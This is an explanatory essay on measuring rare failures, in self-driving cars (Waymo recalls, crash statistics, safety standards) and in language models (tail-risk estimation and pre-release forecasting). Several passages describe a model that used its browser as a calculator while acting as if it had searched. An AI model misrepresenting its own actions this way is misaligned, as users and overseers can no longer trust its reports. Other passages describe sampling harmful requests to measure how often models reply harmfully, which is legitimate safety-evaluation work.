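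A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the example of a language model that sometimes writes insecure code for comparing two secret tokens. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning meant to prevent this. Running 2,000 trials of each version typically produces no failures, so both failure rates are probably below 0.15%, but this doesn't show whether the fine-tuning helped. It took a few hundred thousand trials to show that it had.

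### How many miles a proof takes

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*. They took the fatality rate of human drivers in the United States as 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does better, it must drive

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

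Even a car that is safer than human drivers would often fail this test. If its true fatality rate is half the human rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance is 74%. If one death occurs, the same conclusion requires about 435 million miles, and if two occur, about 578 million.

Less serious events take much less driving to measure. Human drivers average 1.9 crashes per million miles, so about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a car crashes less often than they do. But a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low fatality rate, because a car could reliably avoid scrapes in car parks and still drive into a fallen motorcyclist at full speed.

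### Why every change weakens the evidence

The 3/n bound applies only to the version that completed the trials. Strictly, the count restarts from zero after each update, but a fleet's total mileage usually combines many versions. The old miles still count if engineers can show the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, but this is hard with a learned system because retraining can alter every parameter.

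Updates can also introduce new failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched.

Even a small doubt about an update can outweigh a long safety record. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an update has introduced a flaw that kills someone once per million miles. That possibility alone adds one expected death per 100 million miles, which is nearly the overall death rate for human drivers.

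Repairing a fault also changes the system, so a team that fixes the cause of a fatal crash can't simply delete the crash from the record and still count the miles driven before the repair.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered targets as low as one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years for a single copy. They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. The programs may fail on the same inputs, and ruling this out takes as much testing as showing directly that the software meets the target. Two networks trained on the same data have a similar problem, since the same rare inputs are missing from their training.

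In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what a failure-free record implies about the future. If someone starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

Based on its test record alone, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

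### Splitting the estimate by scenario

One way to use extra knowledge is to divide driving into scenarios. If scenario i occurs fᵢ times per mile and the system fails in a share qᵢ of those cases, then

failures per mile = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + f₃q₃ + …

Logs from ordinary driving can supply the frequencies, and a simulator can supply the failure rates. Suppose a scenario occurs once per million miles, and 3,000 independent simulated trials show no failure. By the rule of three, the system fails in at most one case in 1,000. The scenario's contribution is therefore at most

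1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = one failure per billion miles

The car would have to drive 3 billion miles on the road to establish the same limit, and it would meet the scenario about 3,000 times in that distance. The simulator saves time by skipping the miles between those encounters.

If the team runs 3,000 trials on each of 1,000 such scenarios and sees no failures, the limit for all the scenarios together is still one failure per billion miles. If the failure rates in the separate scenarios added up to more than 1/1,000, at least one of the 3 million trials would probably have failed. Adding the thousand separate limits would give one failure per million miles, which is 1,000 times higher than necessary.

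This calculation is valid only if the simulation is faithful and the list of scenarios is complete. Suppose 1% of the real cases involve low sun that the simulator doesn't reproduce, and the car fails in all of them. The true contribution is then at least one failure per 100 million miles, which is ten times the calculated limit. Running more trials in the same simulator would never reveal the error.

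Scenarios missing from the list contribute nothing to the calculated total, however dangerous they are. An estimate of the missing mass can show how often unlisted scenarios occur, but not how often the system fails in them. If unlisted scenarios occur five times per million miles and the car has a fatal crash in 1% of them, they cause about five fatal crashes per 100 million miles, several times the fatality rate for human drivers.

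### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in a simulator and corrects for this with weights, can speed up testing as well as reinforcement learning. If p(x) is the probability of a run x in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator, then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failed runs

Suppose a pedestrian steps out late in one simulated drive in 1,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 2% of those drives. The true crash rate is 2 in 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary drives would probably include no crashes. If the engineers make the pedestrian step out in half of all drives, 10,000 drives will include about 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002/10,000, or 2 in 100,000. The typical error of this estimate is about 10%. Ordinary simulation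 would need 5 million drives for the same precision.

The altered simulator must still be able to produce every kind of failure. Suppose the car also crashes in 10 of every 100,000 drives because a lorry sheds its load, but the altered simulator never includes such lorries. The estimate stays at 2 in 100,000 while the true rate is 12 in 100,000, and nobody could detect the error from the results.

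Multilevel splitting is an alternative that leaves the probabilities unchanged. Engineers define a series of steps towards failure, such as coming within 5 metres of a pedestrian, then within 1 metre, then hitting them. Whenever a run reaches one of these levels, the simulator makes copies of it and continues each copy separately. If one run in 100 reaches each level from the level before, the collision rate is

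1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = one in a million

With 10,000 runs at each level, this takes 30,000 runs, while ordinary simulation would need tens of millions for similar precision. Liu and Feng point out that good levels are hard to choose in complex problems. The method also helps less with sudden failures, since few runs show signs of approaching them.

### Finding failures without measuring their rate

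Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Adaptive stress testing of airborne collision avoidance systems*. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. It gains points for causing a collision and loses more points the further it was from causing one. Its score also includes the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose at each step.

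Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program receives a higher reward for a likely sequence than for an unlikely one. For example, it would receive a higher reward for three disturbances with a probability of one in 10 each, or one in 1,000 together, than for a single disturbance with a probability of one in 10,000.

The result is a failure that engineers can study and repair, but not a failure rate. The rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a collision, and there might be thousands of others. The failure found also may not matter in practice, because optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

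A search that finds no failures proves little unless the team knows how many of the possible failures it could have found. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the runs are not independent draws from normal use. Nearly all of a search's 100,000 runs might test the same type of junction. The team can test the search's coverage by planting known faults in the system and counting how many it finds. If it finds 19 out of 20, a later search that finds no failures is more reassuring than if it had found five. But real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

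The probability of a rare output can be easy to estimate even when nobody can find an input that produces it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input for a chosen output. Treating the outputs as random gives an estimated probability of one in 2²⁵⁶ for that output.

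### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues (2023) combined a learned search with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the other vehicles in a simulator to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. To estimate the crash rate, they then weighted the results by how likely those manoeuvres were in normal traffic.

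Training these vehicles is a problem of rare events, since most moments on the road contain no information about how to cause a crash. The method removes those moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones, so the remaining data are dense with useful information. Liu and Feng's theorem about training only on rare examples suggests this remedy. They argue that the theorem's main assumption suits this task because uneventful driving usually contains no information about adversarial manoeuvres. Altering behaviour only at critical moments also leaves fewer weights to multiply, so the variance grows less.

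Feng and colleagues report that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real automated car in simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks. If the same gain applied to fatal crashes, the 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

As with any importance sampling, the estimate's accuracy depends on the probabilities used to compute the weights, which here come from a model of normal traffic. The surrounding vehicles existed only in simulation, so the track tests couldn't measure how well the car's sensors detect real vehicles.

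### Very rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. They used small language models, with one to four layers, and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction on random inputs from known distributions. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each method to the computation needed for 65,536 model runs.

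Two methods used importance sampling, which looks for inputs that produce the chosen token. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, can estimate the rate without finding such an input. It records the model's internal activations, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and treats the parts as independent. Every first part can then be paired with every second part, so 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the token.

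Importance sampling was the more accurate approach in these tests. But many of the raw estimates were zero, and the error measure is undefined at zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with an error measure that can handle zeros. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The paper also applied multilevel splitting to the models' internal activations. This method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

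The best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate the failure rate than to overestimate it. Under Wu and Hilton's measure, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Parulekar and Liu found that, with penalties like these, quadratic logit decomposition could beat splitting because it tended to overestimate. When they penalised both errors about equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and about the same on the third. A team deciding whether to release a dangerous system has good reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

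These experiments differ greatly from real deployments. The models were tiny, each input token was drawn independently, and the output was a single token, which a company could block.

### Rare replies to a single prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply once may get a harmful one when it is sent again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of them when it gave one reply per request and always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

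One method for estimating the rate of rare failures with fewer samples draws replies from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each reply by its probability under the original model. Its estimates matched those from direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. But the comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request. If one reply in 10,000 fails, that many samples would contain one failure on average, so the comparison gives little evidence about much rarer failures.

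Reichherzer and colleagues also measure failures in an altered model that fails often, but they can then extrapolate back to the original model's failure rate. They checked 41 estimates against direct counts from large samples, and 37 were within a factor of three. With up to about 1,000 labelled replies, plus some unlabelled ones, the method could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000. When failures took several forms that the altered model didn't always reproduce, weighting sometimes gave badly wrong estimates, while extrapolation avoided the largest errors.

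An accurate failure rate for one prompt may be a poor predictor of the rate for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless changes to a prompt's wording could alter the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

### Extrapolating from small tests

A company may be able to test thousands of prompts before a release, but users will send billions. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of these from a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model's reply shows some unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

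score = −ln(−ln p)

They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of prompts.

In a hypothetical example, the worst prompt in 100 has a p of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1%. The value of −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If this trend continues, −ln p falls by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast for p is 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

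Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

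In these tests, Jones and colleagues used deployments of at most a few hundred thousand prompts and drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. They did not study distribution shift, such as users changing their requests in response to the model.

The forecast can fail even without distribution shift. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of a million prompts will include about 100. If the test includes none, the line is fitted only to the safer prompts.

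In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found large forecasting errors on real prompts labelled toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from a test of 250 prompts underestimated the worst results among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

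One approach is to train the model itself so that its worst results are easier to forecast. The method repeatedly splits a set of training inputs into a small test and a large imitation deployment, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple grid world with rare traps. The training inputs included the rare kinds, so these results don't show that the method would work for a kind that was missing from training.

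### Checking forecasts against real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, they took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their main predictions before looking at the results from actual use.

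Most forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so simulations for chatbots, like those for cars, need to match real conditions closely.

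Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that rates would not change from the previous release. It was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. But rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was more accurate for eight of those. This is useful because a team most needs a forecast when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

If the method simulates N conversations, it can't measure failures much rarer than one in N. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and weighting the results to correct for this, as in importance sampling. This would still miss failures caused by new abilities that the old conversations never required.

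## Deciding whether and how to deploy

Engineers estimate failure rates per input or per mile, but the number of people harmed also depends on how much the system is used. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reported in December 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were adding 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would drive 208 million miles a year and meet a once-in-10-million-mile event about 21 times. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet such an event about once in 830 years.

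The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reasoned this way when it opened an investigation in October 2025. It knew of one robotaxi that had driven around a stopped school bus. The fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, so NHTSA judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before. Weekly mileage has since doubled, so the failure rate per mile would have to halve to keep the number of failures per week the same.

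A team has to decide where the system may run, how to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and how the system should respond to them. The team then has to decide whether to add a second system to check the first, and what evidence would lead them to withdraw the system. Robotaxis are a good test of these measures because their failures on public roads are hard to hide.

### Limits on where the system runs

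A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which a company or regulator allows it to run, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. Excluding a scenario from the domain is often the quickest response to a failure because it needs no retraining.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at more of the times and places where faster roads might flood. It then recalled all 3,791 cars. No car had to visit a garage, because Waymo owns the fleet and could apply the restriction itself. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports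 that in May Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

A limit works only if someone can tell when a car is about to cross it. A map shows where the freeways are, but it may not show a lane closure that began an hour ago. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on June 25.

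The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had tightened its operating limits on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes (Tiền Phong, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*), so the last three incidents happened despite the new limits.

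On November 11, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the country. A complete ban is easier to enforce because it doesn't depend on cars recognising cones. But it stops the freeway trips that were going well, and some of those will move to ordinary streets, which have their own risks.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

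An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags inputs that score above a threshold. The score can be the classifier's lack of confidence, or a rareness score like the one Jiang and colleagues used to find unusual vehicles.

The detector gives high scores to both invalid inputs and valid but rare ones, and it can't tell them apart because the training data contain few examples similar to either. Invalid inputs, such as a picture from a muddy camera or an X-ray of a hand sent to a chest classifier, have no right answer, so the system should ask for a new image. Rare but valid inputs, such as a lorry lying on its side, may be the ones on which a right answer matters most.

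Suppose that 50 of 100,000 inputs are invalid, 500 are valid but rare, and the rest are common. A detector flags 95% of the invalid inputs, 60% of the rare ones and 0.5% of the common ones. It flags about 845 inputs in total, of which about 48 are invalid and 300 are valid but rare. If the system discards every flagged input, it loses most of the rare cases. The system's accuracy on the remaining inputs may well rise, because many of the hardest ones are gone, so a team that measured only this accuracy would think the system had improved.

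Separate checks for invalid inputs help because, for example, a test for a blocked lens doesn't depend on what lorries look like. The team should also measure how often the detector flags valid inputs in each frequency bin, as well as overall.

Detectors can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models to estimate the density of small photographs of animals and vehicles (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). The models assigned higher densities to pictures of house numbers, which they had never trained on, than to the animals and vehicles. A rare combination of ordinary parts, like Koopman's construction worker holding a stop sign, can also get a normal score. A correct detection doesn't help if the system responds wrongly, as when Waymo's car detected the flood and drove on.

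### A coverage guarantee that leaves out rare classes

Conformal prediction lets a classifier express doubt by giving a set of possible labels instead of one. The method guarantees that the set contains the right label for a chosen share of inputs, such as 95%:

1. Collect n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.
2. Score each one as 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
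3. Use the score at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new input comes from the same source as the n examples, the score of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. That score is therefore at or below the threshold at least 95% of the time, however bad the classifier is.

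Coverage is an average over all inputs. If 1% of inputs belong to rare classes, a method whose prediction sets include the right label for 96% of common inputs and for no rare ones has a coverage of 0.99 × 0.96, or just over 95%. The sets are most likely to omit rare classes, because classifiers tend to give them low probabilities.

Setting a separate threshold for each class would guarantee 95% coverage in every class, but it needs at least 19 examples per class. With 18, the threshold's position among the sorted scores is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. Keeping the guarantee then requires including that class in every prediction set. If 5,000 species have fewer than 19 examples each, every photograph gets a list of at least 5,000 names.

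Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) propose two compromises in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*. The first divides each class's probability by its prior before computing the score, as in logit adjustment. This aims to raise average coverage across classes, with each class weighted equally. The second sets each class's threshold between the shared threshold and the class's own. In tests on two long-tailed collections, Pl@ntNet-300K and iNaturalist 2018, these methods could cover rare classes better in exchange for longer lists.

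Neither compromise guarantees 95% coverage for any particular rare class. A team that needs that guarantee for a dangerous disease should collect more than the minimum of 19 examples, because with exactly 19 there is still a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true coverage for the class is below 90%. No threshold can help with a class that the classifier has no label for. The guarantee also no longer holds when the inputs change, as they do when a fleet enters a new city.

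### Abstaining and handing over

A system that recognises its own uncertainty can decline to decide and ask a person. Handing over lowers the expected cost when

system's error rate × harm > cost of handing over + person's error rate × harm

If an error does 1,000 units of harm, handing over to a person does 10, and the person errs 2% of the time, the system should hand over when its own chance of error is above 3%. The person's error rate is easy to forget. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport-accident investigator, describes a hand-over that failed in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car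 drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning.

Many hand-overs can also happen at once. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to much of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises the magazine Fast Company's findings from public records. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign for every direction, but many stopped and stayed there, and there were too few remote staff to help them all. Cars stood still for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 cars off the road manually. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

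In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car needs two minutes of help every five hours, seven assistants are enough on average. If a blackout makes every car need that help every ten minutes, the company needs 200 assistants. A company should therefore plan its staffing around events that affect the whole fleet, and each car should have a safe default that doesn't block the road.

### A second system that checks the first

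An independent check can catch errors that the main system makes with full confidence. Waymo describes a separate validation layer, also based on AI, that runs in each car. It checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision.

A second system that checks the first helps less if both fail on the same inputs. Suppose a driving system proposes a dangerous path once per million miles, and the check misses 1% of these. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the dangerous path, one gets through every 100 million miles. But if a tenth of the dangerous paths come from something that neither system recognises, the check misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or about 11% in total, and one gets through about every 9 million miles.

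Closed lanes are probably one such shared weakness. A rule against entering them can't block a path if neither system has recognised the closure. The closed-lane incidents of October and November came after Waymo had publicly described the layer, so it evidently didn't stop all paths into closed lanes. To judge the layer, a team would have to give it dangerous paths, including some from scenes that the driving system misreads, and count how many it rejects.

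### What the crash record shows

By its own count, Waymo had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 56.7 million driverless miles, according to Claims Journal (2026). The company later claimed that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes, according to CarScoops (2026).

The best outside analysis is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covers four cities from 2021 to 2024. Comparing reported crashes directly would have been unfair to the robotaxis, because companies had to report even scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the crash reports and, of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

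Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 given by Smart Cities Dive. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes. Allowing for chance variation in a count of 64, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in all crashes is about 60% to 76%. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to keep adds uncertainty, but even if they had wrongly excluded as many driverless Waymo crashes as they kept, the rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate.

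The average does not show how much the results varied between cities. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of the study. Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways in those years, and freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. The study is good evidence of fewer crashes on city streets, but it doesn't cover closed freeway lanes. It also can't show whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths, since at the national rate human drivers would have had only about half a fatal crash in 50 million miles. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage.

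### Failures that came back after a fix

The school-bus failures began with an August 2025 software update that changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' movements. The cars already had a feature to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting behind a stopped school bus was in the way, and the car drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to September 22 and the end of the repair to November 17. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between those dates.

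The violations continued after the repair. The Robot Report cites a letter in which the Austin school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. Waymo replies in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March.

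The recall report lists 12 citations in about seven weeks of autumn 2025. At that rate, even ten school weeks would have brought about 17, so a run of zero is strong evidence of improvement, provided the police and bus cameras were as likely to catch a violation as before. The reply also means that the failure persisted for months after the company had declared it fixed.

In another failure, in May 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly at the signal of a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says Waymo finished updating the software on November 6.

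| Failure | Response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | New software, November 2025 | More violations; investigation of the repair from November 2026 |
| Driving into floodwater | Weather and map limits, April 2026 | Service paused in two states in May |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | New limits in April and May 2026, new software in June | 11 more incidents, then a statewide ban |
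| Moving off when an officer is hidden from view | New software, November 2026 | Too early to judge |

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers that driverless cars had repeatedly driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. It added, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Koopman uses the term "edge case" more broadly, but the regulator's point is compatible with his. A company that knew such scenes would occur can't excuse a failure by calling the scene unusual.

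Some of the disruptions could have been predicted to the day. CBS News lists traffic problems during San Francisco's July 4, 2026, fireworks among Waymo's difficulties. According to GSMinfo, the city now uses virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.

### Two readings of the same record

One argument for deployment is that it reduces injuries on average. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state road-safety offices, who wants the technology judged on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video". If the rates in the IIHS study held for 208 million miles a year, Waymo's cars would have nearly 580 fewer crashes than human drivers over the same distance. A year-long ban could therefore do more harm than the failures that prompted it. The actual reduction would be smaller, because some of those miles are driven by empty cars and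 don't replace human driving, and because the rates come from city streets.

The other reading is that a reproducible failure in a foreseeable scenario is a defect, whatever the car's average safety record. A car with excellent airbags must still have working brakes. On this view, the right comparison is with the same car after a repair, because success elsewhere shouldn't excuse a failure the company can remove. Passengers and other drivers also get most of the benefit, while construction workers and children getting off a bus bear the risk of these particular failures.

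The average may also not yet include the worst outcome. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026. If these were independent trials, the chance of a collision in each could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. Several cars entered closures on the same day, so the incidents were not fully independent and the uncertainty is larger.

Under the first reading, a company may release a version if the upper limit on its expected harm per mile is below that of human drivers. Under the second, the company must also show that the version's failure rate in each foreseeable scenario in the operating domain is below a limit set for that scenario.

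A new version might have 1.0 crashes per million miles but pass one stopped school bus in 50, while the old version has 1.3 crashes and passes one bus in 5,000. If the crashes are equally severe, the first rule favours releasing the new version and the second would block it.

The second rule needs a test for reproducibility, because one bad outcome doesn't establish a defect. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Engineers could test whether this was a reproducible failure by varying the child's speed and distance in a reactive simulator and comparing the car's response with that of a careful driver. Without a standard like this, the rule would forbid every system, because every system fails in some situation that somebody can name.

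The best rule is probably to use the average to decide whether the fleet may run, and the scenario limits to decide where. California has in effect done this by barring driverless Waymo cars from freeways while allowing them on city streets. Some failures are harder to handle because no practical limit can exclude them. School buses share the streets with other traffic, so keeping robotaxis away from the buses could mean stopping the service for several hours each school day.

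### What the standards ask about unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, the software can fail to recognise a fallen rider even when the camera works as designed. The standard's term for the underlying weakness is "functional insufficiency", which NHTSA also used in its July letter.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer has to improve the system or restrict its use. The developer also has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard leaves it to the developer to set and justify the target, so driving a fixed number of miles isn't enough to comply.

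UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. It also requires indicators that the company monitors after release. If the safety case includes the claim that cars stop for school buses, one car that drives past a stopped bus is evidence against that claim, even if nobody is hurt and the event would not appear in a count of crashes.

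Governments are moving in the same direction. A United Nations regulation adopted on June 24, 2026, with US support, includes requirements for a safety case and for monitoring after deployment, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). NHTSA's own interim guidance is narrower, covering companies that want exemptions to sell or operate vehicles that don't meet every existing standard. The accompanying notice says that permission can start with a small, slow service and change as the technology develops or problems arise. This is a reasonable way to deal with unknown scenarios because it limits how many the fleet encounters before anyone has learned from the first few.

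NHTSA has also started work on performance requirements for automated driving. US law requires such standards to use objective terms, and a fixed test can include only scenarios that someone has thought of. Broader safety guidance, the first major federal guidance since 2017, is still being drafted, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

Crash reporting has a similar gap. US companies must report crashes, and NHTSA received reports of 517 involving automated driving systems in the second half of 2025. But these reports don't cover a car that passes a school bus without crashing. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator opened its school-bus investigation after a media report.

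### Counting new kinds of surprise

A surprise, in this sense, is an event that the safety case did not anticipate, whether or not it caused harm. A company can record each one, group them into kinds and use the Good–Turing method to estimate how fast new kinds will arrive:

new kinds per mile ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / miles driven

The reasoning is the same as for a data set, with miles in place of inputs.

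Suppose that after 100 million miles the log contains 30 kinds of surprise that have occurred only once. A new kind should then turn up about every 3.3 million miles, or slightly more than once a week for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. If one new kind in 20 injures someone the first time it occurs, new kinds cause about 1.5 injuries per 100 million miles. The company can set a limit in advance and stop expanding the fleet until this estimate is below it.

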